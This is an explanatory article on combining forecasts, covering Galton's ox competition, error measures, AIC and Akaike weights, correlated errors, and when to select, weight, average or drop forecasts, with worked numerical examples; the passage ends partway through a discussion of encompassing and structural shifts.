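# Which forecasts to combine: selection, weighting and averaging as points on one scale

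## What is a combined forecast, and why does averaging reduce error?

A combined forecast is a single prediction made from two or more predictions of the same quantity. The simplest kind is the plain average. If four economic models predict growth of 1, 2, 2 and 3 per cent next year, the combined forecast is 2 per cent. Other kinds give some forecasts more weight than others, or use the median (the middle value when the forecasts are sorted) instead of the mean.

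Combining forecasts is now common in economics, retailing, energy and epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many groups built models to forecast deaths. As Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting*, such models are usually combined because it is hard to know which one will be the most accurate. Research on combining has grown too, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, found that it accounted for almost 14 per cent of forecasting papers published in 2021.

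### Where the practice comes from

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of a competition at a livestock show. Competitors, some of them butchers and farmers, guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entries, which left 787 guesses. He favoured the median because he reasoned that, if the guesses were votes, a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1207 lb, against a true weight of 1198 lb.

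Both numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1197 lb, so the plain average had no error to the nearest pound. One competition is weak evidence, and a result that exact must be partly luck.

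The idea is older than Galton. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces it to Laplace, who worked out a formula for combining two statistical estimates early in the nineteenth century but judged it unusable without knowing how the errors were distributed. Modern work on combining forecasts began in the late 1960s with studies by D. J. Reid and by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighted them by their past errors, and showed that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Wallis thinks Bates and Granger would very likely have cited Galton's ox study had they known of it.

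### How to score a forecast

A point forecast is one number for an unknown quantity, such as "the shop will sell 500 umbrellas in March", rather than a range or a probability. The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so if the shop sells 480, the error is +20.

Bias is the average error over many forecasts, keeping the plus and minus signs. A forecaster who tends to forecast too high has a positive bias; errors of +20, +30 and +10, for example, give a bias of +20. An unbiased forecaster can still be inaccurate, since errors of +10, −10, +20 and −20 average to zero. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without their signs, which gives 15 for those four. The mean squared error squares each error before averaging, which gives 250. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so four errors of 15 would have the same mean absolute error but a lower mean squared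 error, 225.

Scores of this kind make a model look more accurate than it is if they are calculated on the data used to build it. An out-of-sample test avoids this by scoring forecasts on data not used to fit the model. For example, a shop could fit a sales model to data from 2015 to 2022, then compare its forecasts for 2023 with actual sales. If the shop uses the 2023 scores to choose among three models, 2023 is a validation period. The winner's 2023 score is also slightly too favourable, because the model may have won partly by luck, so a fair test of the choice needs data from 2024.

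Cross-validation rotates which part of the data is held back. With sales records from 100 shops, an analyst might form five groups of twenty, fit the model on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for scoring. Time series can seldom be divided this freely. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, explain that many models depend on the order of the observations, so the minimum workable version is a validation period that follows the fitting period. The forecaster can get more test forecasts from that period by making a new forecast from each successive date. With twelve held-back months and forecasts three months ahead, there are ten starting points.

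An information criterion holds back no data at all. The best known, the Akaike information criterion or AIC, sets a model's fit against its complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood (how probable the fitted model makes the data that occurred), and a lower AIC is better. A model with three parameters and a log-likelihood of −100 has an AIC of 206. If three more parameters raise the log-likelihood only to −98.5, the AIC rises to 209 and the simpler model is preferred. The AIC can be used in fewer situations than a validation period. As Kourentzes and colleagues point out, it can compare only models estimated on the same sample, and it requires a likelihood, which a sales manager's judgment does not have.

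### Two forecasts

Suppose the outcome is 100 and two forecasters predict 90 and 106. They miss by 10 and 6, but their average, 98, misses by only 2 because their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. Now suppose they predict 104 and 112. Their average, 108, misses by 8, which is halfway between their own misses of 4 and 12. When both forecasts are on the same side of the outcome, their errors don't cancel, and averaging gives the same absolute error you would expect from picking one of the two at random.

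In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on different sides of it. When two judges' estimates bracket the truth, the absolute error of their average is smaller than the average of their absolute errors. When both estimates are on the same side, the two are equal. Averaging therefore gives a lower mean absolute error than the average judge if the judges ever bracket the truth. Many people do not believe this. Participants in Larrick and Soll's experiments commonly thought that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

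The guarantee applies only to the average judge, so the better judge may still beat the combined forecast. Forecasts of 99 and 120 also bracket a true value of 100, but their mean of 109.5 is much worse than 99. When two forecasts bracket the truth and miss it by a and b, with a the smaller miss, their mean misses by (b − a)/2. The mean is therefore closer than both forecasts if and only if b is less than 3a. Someone who could tell in advance which forecaster would be this much closer would do better to ignore the other, so the case for averaging depends on how rarely anyone can tell.

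Squared error is a bit kinder to the average. For any set of forecasts of one outcome, simple algebra gives:

average squared error of the forecasts = squared error of their mean + variance of the forecasts around their mean

If the true value is 100, forecasts of 104 and 112 have squared errors of 16 and 144, which average 80. Their mean, 108, has a squared error of 64. The difference of 16 is the average squared distance of the two forecasts from their mean. Whenever forecasts differ, the squared error of their mean is therefore lower than their average squared error, even if they all err in the same direction.

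Galton's ox is an extreme case of the same identity. The mean guess was exactly right, and the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the typical competitor was off by about 62 lb and averaging removed all of that error. The true weight fell 353rd in the ranked list of 787 guesses, so hundreds were too low and hundreds were too high.

Forecasts made by professionals or by statistical models seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping information and similar methods that component forecasts usually draw on. Hendry and Clements (2002) accept that combining a forecast biased upwards with one biased downwards can improve on either, but they doubt that this explains much of the benefit of combining. It is unclear why anyone would build systematically biased models, and there are other ways to deal with a bias.

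### Many forecasts with shared errors

The same reasoning extends to any number of forecasts once we measure how much their errors tend to move together, which is called the error correlation. At a correlation of 1, the errors of two forecasts move together perfectly, and at 0 they have no tendency to move in the same direction.

Take n forecasts, all unbiased, each with an error variance of 1, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation r. The error of their equal-weight mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of each error with every other. There are n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n squared, so:

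error variance of the mean = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)r

With no bias, this is also the expected squared error. The table gives its value for three levels of correlation.

| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts removes 40 per cent of the error variance. Adding fifteen more removes only another 7.5 percentage points, and no number of forecasts will bring the variance below 0.50. In general, going from n forecasts to n + 1 lowers the variance by (1 − r)/[n(n + 1)], which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². At r = 0.5, the second forecast lowers the variance by 0.25 and the twenty-first by about 0.001.

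When r is positive, one can think of each error as a common part with variance r, shared by all the forecasts, plus a separate part with variance 1 − r, unique to each forecast. The separate parts partly cancel in the mean, so their contribution to the variance falls to (1 − r)/n. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged. If every model misses a coming recession because none has data on bank lending, the average misses it too, and adding more models of the same sort will not help. A bias that all the forecasts share survives for the same reason. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) treat an estimate as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias, and averaging is sure to reduce only the random error.

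The formula also implies that n correlated forecasts are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. Clemen and Winkler derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), and Broomell and Budescu give it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009). Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth 1/r, which is two in this case.

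Correlations in practice are often higher than 0.5. Broomell and Budescu collect published correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.82, averaging an unlimited number of economic models would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. These figures can overstate the problem where they measure correlation between estimates rather than between errors, because two accurate forecasters will agree simply because both are right.

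Economic forecasts from the 1970s and early 1980s allow a more direct check. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared four major American econometric models of the growth of gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the models' mean squared errors ranged from 18.94 to 21.57, and the error of their plain average was 18.17, slightly lower than any of them. If the models' errors had been unrelated, averaging would have reduced the mean squared error to about 5. If we treat the four models as equally accurate, the formula implies an error correlation of roughly 0.87, well inside the range for economic modelling.

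Two quarters ahead, the averaged forecast did less well. It scored 31.94, better than the four models' mean score of 33.97 but worse than the two best models, which scored 29.06 and 29.79. The weakest model scored 42.26.

The formula is not a reliable guide for unequal scores like these, because it assumes that all the forecasts are equally good and equally correlated. Under that assumption, there is no reason to treat any forecast differently, and the only drawback of adding another is the work of producing it. Real forecasts differ in accuracy, and some are near copies of others. Clemen reports that Hogarth recommended, on theoretical grounds, consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more of them the more they differ, but this does not settle which forecasters to choose.

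The candidate set is all the forecasts available, and the pool is the forecasts that someone keeps and combines. A forecaster with a large candidate set has to decide which forecasts to include in the average and how much weight to give each. Weights estimated from past errors often do no better than equal weights, even though it seems natural to give more weight to forecasts with better records. Researchers call this result the forecast combination puzzle. To leave out the weakest model in the GNP example, a forecaster would have had to know beforehand which of the four was going to score 42.26.

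## How can selecting, weighting and averaging be points on one scale?

Someone with ten sales models can use the one with the best record or average all ten. Kourentzes and colleagues argue that these are the two extremes of a single procedure, although forecasters have usually treated them as competing methods. Selecting a model means combining a pool of one, while the complete average (the equal-weight mean of every candidate forecast) combines a pool of ten. Pools of two to nine lie in between.

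Kourentzes and colleagues use "pooling" to mean choosing a subset of forecasts. Others, including Stock and Watson in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (1998), use the word for any combining of forecasts.

In *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria*, Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos ran a simulation across the whole range of set sizes. They fitted 1,944 models to a monthly series of airline passenger numbers and combined randomly chosen sets of them, from two models up to all 1,944. They call a set of one "model selection".

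### Three separate decisions

Kourentzes and colleagues also separate three decisions that forecasters often make together: which forecasts to include in the pool, which criterion to use to rank or weight them, and which operator to use to combine them into a single number.

The same criterion can serve for selection or for weighting.

| Criterion | Used to select | Used to weight |
|---|---|---|
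| None | Pick a forecast at random | Equal weights |
| AIC | Take the lowest AIC | Akaike weights (explained below) |
| Error in a validation period | Take the lowest error | Weights proportional to 1/error |

With no criterion, averaging the forecasts is better than picking one, because the squared error of their mean is never higher than their average squared error. Averaging has no such guarantee in the other two rows, because a good criterion might find the best forecast.

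Different criteria often rank different forecasts first. Barrow and colleagues compared the AIC with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity more heavily, on 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition. Among exponential smoothing models, which forecast by giving the most recent data the most weight, the two criteria led to the same model for only 57 per cent of the series. Yet accuracy was similar, with a mean error of 14.38 per cent for selection by AIC and 14.29 per cent for selection by BIC. This suggests that when the criteria led to different models, many of those models were about equally good.

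A forecaster can also use one criterion to form the pool and another to weight its members. Kourentzes and colleagues tested this but advise against it, because the two criteria rank the forecasts differently. They note that the practice is still common. For example, an analyst who uses AIC to pick the best model from a family has already decided which members to try, usually by criteria that nobody recorded.

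The operator matters most when one forecast is far from the rest. If three managers predict sales of 480, 500 and 610 umbrellas, the mean is 530 and the median is 500. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, treated the weights and the operator as separate choices. They combined up to 90 methods of forecasting how bad the worst days on a stock market will be. One of their schemes takes a mean weighted by past accuracy, and a variant takes a weighted median.

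A method in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) handles selection, weighting and averaging in separate steps. It fits a regression that drops weak predictors, repeats the fit at several nearby settings, and keeps the forecasters that are retained in more than 40 per cent of the fits. It weights these forecasters using their errors on the two most recent observations, then takes the weighted 44th percentile of their forecasts, which is slightly below the weighted median. A simpler variant selects forecasters with a single fit of the regression and takes the unweighted median.

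The three decisions are separate in principle but affect one another. The weights and the operator make no difference in a pool of one, and the mean and the median are the same in an equally weighted pool of two. Kourentzes and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mode, the most common value among the forecasts, was the best operator, but only with around 30 forecasts to estimate it from. Choosing the mode therefore favours a large pool.

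### Selection and averaging as weights

We can write every option as a set of weights. Each of n forecasts gets a weight of zero or more, the weights add up to one, and the combined forecast is the weighted mean. Selection gives one forecast a weight of 1 and the rest 0. An equally weighted pool of m forecasts gives each member 1/m and the rest 0. The complete average gives each forecast 1/n. Any other set of weights is unequal weighting.

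*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) finds that most combination methods use weights that add up to one and are never negative. If every forecast is unbiased, weights that add up to one keep the combined forecast unbiased. The ban on negative weights reflects an assumption that every candidate forecast has something useful to contribute.

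Dropping a forecast means setting its weight to zero and scaling up the other weights so that they again add up to one. Suppose three forecasts have weights of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. Dropping the third raises the other two weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. Their ratio stays the same, so the forecaster's view of the two forecasts' relative merits hasn't changed.

### Two ways to turn an average into a selection

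Akaike weights are the weighting counterpart of selection by AIC. For each model, take the gap Δ between its AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. Then:

weight of model i = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / sum of exp(−Δⱼ/2) over all the models

Gaps of 0, 2 and 10 give exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−5) = 0.0067. Dividing each by their sum, 1.375, gives weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. People often read each weight as the probability that the model is the best in the set, given the data. In the earlier example of two models with AICs of 206 and 209, selection gives the more complex model no weight, while Akaike weighting gives it 18 per cent.

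The AIC gaps between models tend to widen as data accumulate. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, and one fits better by 0.01 of log-likelihood per observation. The AIC gap is 2 after 100 observations and 10 after 500, so the weaker model's weight falls from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent. With a long series, Akaike weighting can therefore be nearly the same as selection, even if the forecaster did not intend to select. Kourentzes and colleagues saw a related effect in their tests, where weights of this type were already close to zero for unsuitable models and forming a smaller pool changed little.

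For more control, a forecaster can replace the half in the formula with an adjustable number. Setting it to zero gives every model the same weight, while setting it to 2 gives the three models above weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero.

The other route uses past errors, so it also works for forecasts that have no likelihood. It makes each weight proportional to 1/MSE^k, where MSE is the forecast's past mean squared error and k is a number the forecaster chooses:

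weight of forecast i = (1/MSEᵢ^k) / sum of (1/MSEⱼ^k) over all the forecasts

The World Bank's *Forecast Combination* uses this formula, following Stock and Watson's 1998 experiments. At k = 0 the errors do not affect the weights, and at k = 1 the weights are inversely proportional to mean squared error, as in one of the schemes Bates and Granger proposed in 1969. The table shows the weights for three forecasts with mean squared errors of 1, 1.25 and 2.

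| Setting | MSE 1 | MSE 1.25 | MSE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (complete average) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| k = 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| k = 5 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| k = 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| No limit (selection) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1 the weights are usually close to equal, because forecasts worth considering seldom differ much in accuracy. For the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of nominal GNP from the four American econometric models described earlier, k = 1 would give the worst model 88 per cent as much weight as the best, and even k = 10 would give it 27 per cent as much. Only a very high k would come close to selecting one of these models, and their records give little reason to do so.

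In practice, forecasters do adjust how strongly the weights favour more accurate models. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), an entry to the M4 forecasting competition, describes three formulas for turning a model's percentage error into a weight: the inverse of the error, the square of the inverse, and the exponential of the inverse. The entrants compared errors on held-out data and chose the plain inverse for hourly series, the exponential for weekly series and the square for everything else.

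Taylor and Wang use a scheme with one parameter, which gives the simple average when it is near zero and the single best method when it is large. They re-estimate the parameter every day from the previous 1,800 days of data, so the same scheme can act like averaging in one year and like selection in another.

Another version uses only the ranking of the forecasts. Wang and colleagues describe weights proportional to exp(β(N + 1 − i)) for the forecast ranked i out of N. With three forecasts and β = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, however far ahead the best forecast was. This protects the weights from a single extreme error, but it ignores how much better the best forecast was.

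### Is it really one scale?

With only two forecasts, selecting, weighting and averaging are points on one scale because the weights are w and 1 − w. Setting w to 1 selects the first forecast, 0.5 averages the two, and 0 selects the second. Other values between 0 and 1 weight them unequally.

With three forecasts, the possible weights fill a triangle. Selecting one forecast puts the weights at a corner, averaging two equally puts them at the midpoint of a side, and averaging all three equally puts them at the centre. Cutting the pool from three to two to one makes the weights jump from the centre to the midpoint of a side and then to a corner. Raising k moves them from the centre towards the same corner along a curve inside the triangle, where every forecast still has some weight.

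Pool size and inequality of weights are therefore different dimensions. The "effective number" of forecasts, a common summary of how spread out the weights are, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 2 both for weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 and for weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A single number for the amount of averaging can therefore be the same for two sets of weights that produce different combined forecasts. If the forecasts are 90, 100 and 130, the first set gives 95 and the second gives 98.3.

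Wang and colleagues describe a method by Diebold and Shin (2019) that first sets the weights of some forecasts to zero, then pulls the remaining weights towards equality. It therefore moves in both dimensions, towards selection in pool size and towards averaging in the weights.

The two dimensions also affect a company's workload differently. A forecast with a weight of 0.005 takes as much work to produce as one with a weight of 0.5, and a company can stop maintaining a model only if its forecast has a weight of exactly zero. Kourentzes and colleagues list saving this work among the aims of pooling.

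Even the scale from a pool of one to a pool of n depends on a ranking. Kourentzes and colleagues used 30 exponential smoothing models in their tests. Once a criterion has ranked them, there are 30 pools to consider, from the best model alone to all 30. Without a ranking, there are more than a billion possible pools, and two pools of the same size may have no model in common. The ranking comes from noisy past data and doesn't reflect the correlation between the models' errors, so the top five may be near copies of one another.

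The median doesn't fit on the triangle the way the weighted means do. Like selection, it gives all the weight to one manager in the umbrella example, the one who said 500. But that manager may have no better record than the others, and the middle forecast may come from someone else next month. The median's weights depend on the forecasts themselves, which is why Kourentzes and colleagues need to treat the operator as a separate decision.

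### Weights that fall outside the picture

If weights are non-negative and add up to one, the combined forecast can never be lower than the lowest forecast or higher than the highest. For example, if the true value is 100 and the forecasts are 104 and 112, the best possible result is 104, which a forecaster can get only by selecting the first forecast.

Regression estimates weights by fitting past outcomes to past forecasts. Unless the forecaster adds constraints, some weights may be negative and the total may not be one. For the forecasts of 104 and 112, weights of 1.3 and −0.3 give 101.6, and weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give 96.8. Both results are closer to 100 than either forecast, because weights like these can correct an error that all the forecasts share.

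Neither set is a compromise between selecting and averaging, so the unified view leaves out a family of methods. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Radchenko and co-authors (2023) that negative weights are likely when the candidate forecasts are highly correlated, which is usual in economics. Whether anyone can estimate such weights well enough to benefit from them is a separate question. Zou and colleagues describe researchers' choice of constraints as rather arbitrary in practice.

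### A poor candidate set

Kourentzes and colleagues imagine a series with no trend and no seasonal pattern. If all the forecasts to be combined come from seasonal models, any weighted average of them will be inappropriate, including one with equal weights or Akaike weights.

Suppose a shop sells about 500 bags of flour every month. By chance, its last few Decembers were busy, and three seasonal models predict 540, 560 and 575 bags for the next one. Any selection, pool or set of weights in the triangle gives a forecast between 540 and 575. The models were fitted to the same chance pattern in the same data, so their errors don't cancel.

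The weights depend only on how the models compare with each other, so they don't show whether all the models are poor. Adding 1,000 to every AIC leaves the gaps unchanged, so the Akaike weights stay the same. Multiplying every mean squared error by ten doesn't change the power-of-error weights either. A model with an Akaike weight of 0.73 may therefore still forecast badly.

Kourentzes and colleagues use the example to argue for pooling, but pooling helps only if the candidate set contains at least one suitable model. If all the candidates are seasonal, so is every subset of them. They accept that their approach doesn't fully remove this problem, but they think it lets a forecaster start with a larger and more varied candidate set and then narrow it by pooling. In the flour example, the set would include some non-seasonal models from the start.

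Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, make a similar complaint about research in general. They say that combining forecasts involves deciding which to include and how to weight them, and that researchers have given the first decision relatively little attention. They warn that equal weights will stop being hard to beat if many poor forecasts dominate the set. Any result about the best way to combine forecasts therefore depends partly on which forecasts were collected.

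### One search in place of two doctrines

The unified view is most useful for organising a decision. Forecasters no longer have to choose between selecting and combining as rival approaches, because they can compare both on a validation period. With 30 ranked models and four values of k, there are over a hundred settings to compare, including selecting one model and averaging all 30. A forecaster who chooses either of those two has to explain why adding a second model, or dropping the thirtieth, would not be better.

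In the validation period, the best of these settings can't do worse than selection or the complete average, because both are among the settings compared. On new data, it can. The more settings a forecaster compares, the more likely it is that the best one did well by chance, especially when the validation period is short. The complete average needs no search, so it avoids this risk, but it includes every bad forecast in the candidate set.

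## When does dropping a forecast help, and can weak ones be spotted in advance?

A bad forecast does less damage in an average than on its own, because it has only a share of the weight. But dropping it raises the weights on the other forecasts and leaves fewer errors to cancel one another. Kourentzes and colleagues show that, for unbiased forecasts with fixed weights, dropping some helps when raising the remaining weights adds less variance than the dropped forecasts contributed.

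In symbols, let σᵢⱼ be the covariance between the errors of forecasts i and j, which is simply the error variance when i and j are the same forecast. Let wᵢ be a forecast's weight before the drop and w*ᵢ its weight afterwards, scaled up so that the weights still add up to one. Dropping helps if:

sum of σᵢⱼ(w*ᵢw*ⱼ − wᵢwⱼ) over pairs of kept forecasts < sum of σᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all other pairs

The "other pairs" are those with at least one dropped forecast. The inequality that Kourentzes and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which both forecasts are dropped. That is enough if the dropped forecasts' errors are uncorrelated with the kept forecasts' errors. But forecast errors are usually correlated, and then the pairs with one dropped and one kept forecast matter a great deal.

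### Ten forecasts, one of them weak

Suppose nine forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and every pair has an error correlation of r. A tenth has variance v and the same correlation with each of the nine. All have equal weight. The error variance of the mean is then:

without the tenth: (9 + 72r)/81

with the tenth: (9 + 72r + v + 18r√v)/100

The term 18r√v comes from the tenth forecast's covariance with each of the other nine, counted twice. If r is 0, the mean of nine has a variance of 0.111 and the mean of ten has a variance of (9 + v)/100, so dropping the tenth helps only if v is more than 2.11. The table gives the break-even value of v for three correlations and shows how keeping the tenth forecast changes squared error.

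| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping helps if v is above | 2.11 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Effect of keeping it, v = 1.2 | −8.2% | +0.9% | +1.6% |
| Effect of keeping it, v = 2 | −1.0% | +7.5% | +8.2% |
| Effect of keeping it, v = 4 | +17.0% | +20.6% | +20.9% |

When errors are unrelated, a tenth forecast with twice the error variance of the other nine is still worth keeping. When errors are highly correlated, averaging the first nine has already removed most of the error that averaging can remove, so the tenth has to be nearly as good as the rest. At a correlation of 0.8, it helps only if its error variance is less than 1.03 times that of the others. The limit is this low mainly because the tenth forecast's errors covary with those of the other nine. Without those covariances, it would be 15.6 times.

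Although the break-even point is only 1.03, keeping a forecast with a variance moderately above it does little harm. At r = 0.8, keeping one with a variance of 1.2 raises squared error by less than 2 per cent, while keeping one with a variance of 4 raises it by about 21 per cent.

The small losses do add up if there are many weak forecasts. If five of the ten have a variance of 1.2 and r is still 0.8, averaging all ten gives a squared error 7 per cent higher than averaging the good five. If those five have a variance of 2, it is 42 per cent higher.

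Bias works differently, because averaging ten forecasts divides the bias of any one of them by ten before it is squared. Suppose the tenth forecast has a variance of 1, like the others, but is too high by 3 on average. Its mean squared error is ten times theirs, yet keeping it raises the squared error of the average by only about 11 per cent. A forecaster can also easily see a steady bias in past errors and subtract it instead of dropping the forecast.

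Kourentzes and colleagues expect dropping forecasts to help most when some candidates are outlying forecasts from models that fit badly, and less when all the models are well designed. They think bad fits are common in business. For example, SAP APO, a widely used planning system, offers a fixed menu of methods, and often none of them suits the data.

### What a track record can reveal

A forecaster doesn't know the true error variances and has to estimate them from past errors. Suppose there are 30 past errors for each forecast, normally distributed and unrelated from one date to the next. The ratio of two estimated variances then has a standard error, as a proportion of the ratio, of about:

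2√[(1 − r²)/30]

This comes to 22 per cent at r = 0.8 and 37 per cent at r = 0. Two forecasts are easier to compare when their errors are highly correlated, because the same shocks affect both and a difference in their records is less likely to be due to luck.

Even at r = 0.8, a forecast with a true variance of 1.2 is less than one standard error from the others. Distinguishing it with reasonable confidence, at two standard errors, would take about 170 past errors, which is 14 years of monthly forecasts or 43 years of quarterly ones. At the break-even variance of 1.03, it would take several thousand. But a forecast with a variance of 4 is about six standard errors away, so 30 past errors are enough.

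Very bad forecasts do real harm but are easy to detect, and the slightly weak ones that are almost impossible to detect do little harm. Moderately weak forecasts are the difficult cases. With 30 past errors at r = 0.8, the smallest variance that stands out by two standard errors is about 1.55, and keeping such a forecast would make the combined forecast about 5 per cent worse.

Real records are less informative than this. Forecasts made several months ahead have overlapping errors, so 30 of them contain less information than 30 separate ones. A few extreme errors can also dominate a variance. And even if ten forecasts were equally good, the highest past mean squared error would on average be about 60 per cent above the lowest. A gap that would be convincing between two forecasts chosen beforehand may therefore be normal between the best and worst of ten.

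This supports a lenient cut-off. Hendry and Clements (2002) reach a similar view in *Pooling of Forecasts*, mainly from theory. They defend averaging across models but add that a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts, or perhaps a median may be needed, because one very poor forecast would make the average needlessly worse.

### A weaker forecast can be worth more than a better one

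In the ten-forecast example, the tenth forecast was as correlated with the others as they were with each other. If its correlation with them differs, ranking the forecasts by accuracy can be misleading.

The mean of the same nine forecasts at r = 0.8 has an error variance of 0.822. Adding a tenth forecast with a variance of 2, twice that of each of the nine, and a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them lowers the variance of the mean by about 10 per cent, to 0.737. Adding instead a forecast with a variance of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9 with each of the nine raises the variance of the mean slightly, to 0.829, even though this forecast is more accurate than any of them. Someone who chose between these two forecasts by their past errors would therefore pick the one that makes the mean less accurate.

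The general rule for an equal-weight mean of m forecasts is that adding another helps if:

v + 2mc < (2m + 1)V

Here V is the error variance of the existing mean, v is the error variance of the new forecast, and c is the covariance between their errors. In a large pool, the terms multiplied by m dominate, so the rule is approximately c < V. The new forecast's accuracy then matters mainly through its effect on c. In the example, a forecast with variance 2 is worth adding if its correlation with each of the nine existing forecasts is below about 0.54, and one with variance 4 is worth adding if the correlation is below about 0.32.

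A weak forecast can still help if it gets the right weight. Hendry and Clements reworked an example from Bates and Granger, who combined a linear and an exponential trend model of the output of the British gas, electricity and water industries for 1950 to 1965. The linear model did much worse, with squared errors totalling 263.3, against 84.4 for the exponential model. Even so, giving the linear model a weight of 0.16 reduced the total to 78.8.

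With equal weights, the total would have been about 110, and dropping the straight line would have been right. Whether the forecast was worth keeping therefore depended on its weight. The weight of 0.16 also depends on all sixteen years' errors, which nobody knew at the time.

Hendry and Clements then found that the combination had worked because the straight line tended to forecast too low and the exponential trend too high. When they corrected each forecast for its average past error, the exponential trend alone scored 77.0, and giving the straight line any positive weight made the forecast worse. Using the exponential model to forecast changes in output instead of its level improved its score further, to 59.0. The weaker model had helped by crudely correcting a fault in the stronger one, and fixing that fault directly worked better.

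A weaker model can help for reasons other than bias. In a simulation by Hendry and Clements, an outcome depends on two positively correlated variables, and each of two models uses only one of them. Fitted to 20 observations, the models had mean squared errors of 1.20 and 0.63. The plain average of their forecasts had an error of 0.29, less than half that of the stronger model.

This happened because leaving out one variable led each model to overstate the effect of the other. When one variable was unusually high compared with the other, one model forecast too high and the other too low. When Hendry and Clements made the variables negatively correlated and added a sudden jump in one of them, both models missed in the same direction. Their errors were 2.54 and 1.64, and the average forecast had an error of 1.94, worse than the better model's.

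The simulation gives the two models completely separate information, which is rare in practice. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann looked for such separation by combining time-series models with a survey of professional forecasters. Forecasters can use news, such as an announced change of policy, that isn't in the past data the models are fitted to. Across 14 American economic variables and four horizons, the average survey forecast beat the best time-series model in 36 of 56 cases. Averaging the survey with the models mostly improved on the models alone but did not systematically improve on the survey alone, so a weaker forecast may add nothing even if it comes from a different method.

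The correlations needed to find out are also hard to estimate. Ten forecasts have 45 pairwise correlations, and errors in estimating them carry over into any weights or choices based on them. Accuracy is easier to measure, which helps explain why forecasters so often rank forecasts by accuracy alone.

### Dropping what another forecast already contains

Encompassing is a formal criterion for whether one forecast adds useful information to another. Forecast A encompasses forecast B if B would get a weight of zero in the combination of the two that minimizes expected squared error.

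A forecaster can test this by regression. The idea is to see whether A's past errors are related to the gaps between B and A:

outcome − A = λ(B − A) + remaining error

If the outcome tends to be above A when B is above A, then λ is positive and B contains information A lacks. If λ is zero, A encompasses B. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann give the same rule for more than two forecasts, which is that an additional forecast should have a non-zero weight only if it explains some of the errors of those already included.

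Suppose two models forecast ice cream sales. Model A uses the day of the week and the temperature, while model B uses only the day of the week. A is correctly specified and has an error variance of 1. Omitting temperature adds a further variance of 1 to B's errors, so B has an error variance of 2. The average of the two forecasts misses half of the temperature effect, so its error variance is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. This is 25 per cent higher than A's, even though the correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.71, well below 1.

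The classical advice is therefore to test for encompassing before averaging and to drop the encompassed forecasts. This matters more with equal weights than with regression weights, since regression will give an encompassed forecast a weight near zero anyway. Hendry and Clements accept this advice when the process being forecast is stationary, meaning that its average level, variability and relationships over time stay the same. They also show why the advice can fail when these change.

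Their counterexample involves a sudden shift in the average level of a series. Economists often use equilibrium-correction models, which forecast that a variable will move back towards its long-run level. A simpler kind of model forecasts changes from the latest value and does not assume a fixed long-run level. In stable times, the equilibrium-correction model may encompass the simpler one. After a shift, it keeps forecasting a return to the old level, while the simpler model adapts.

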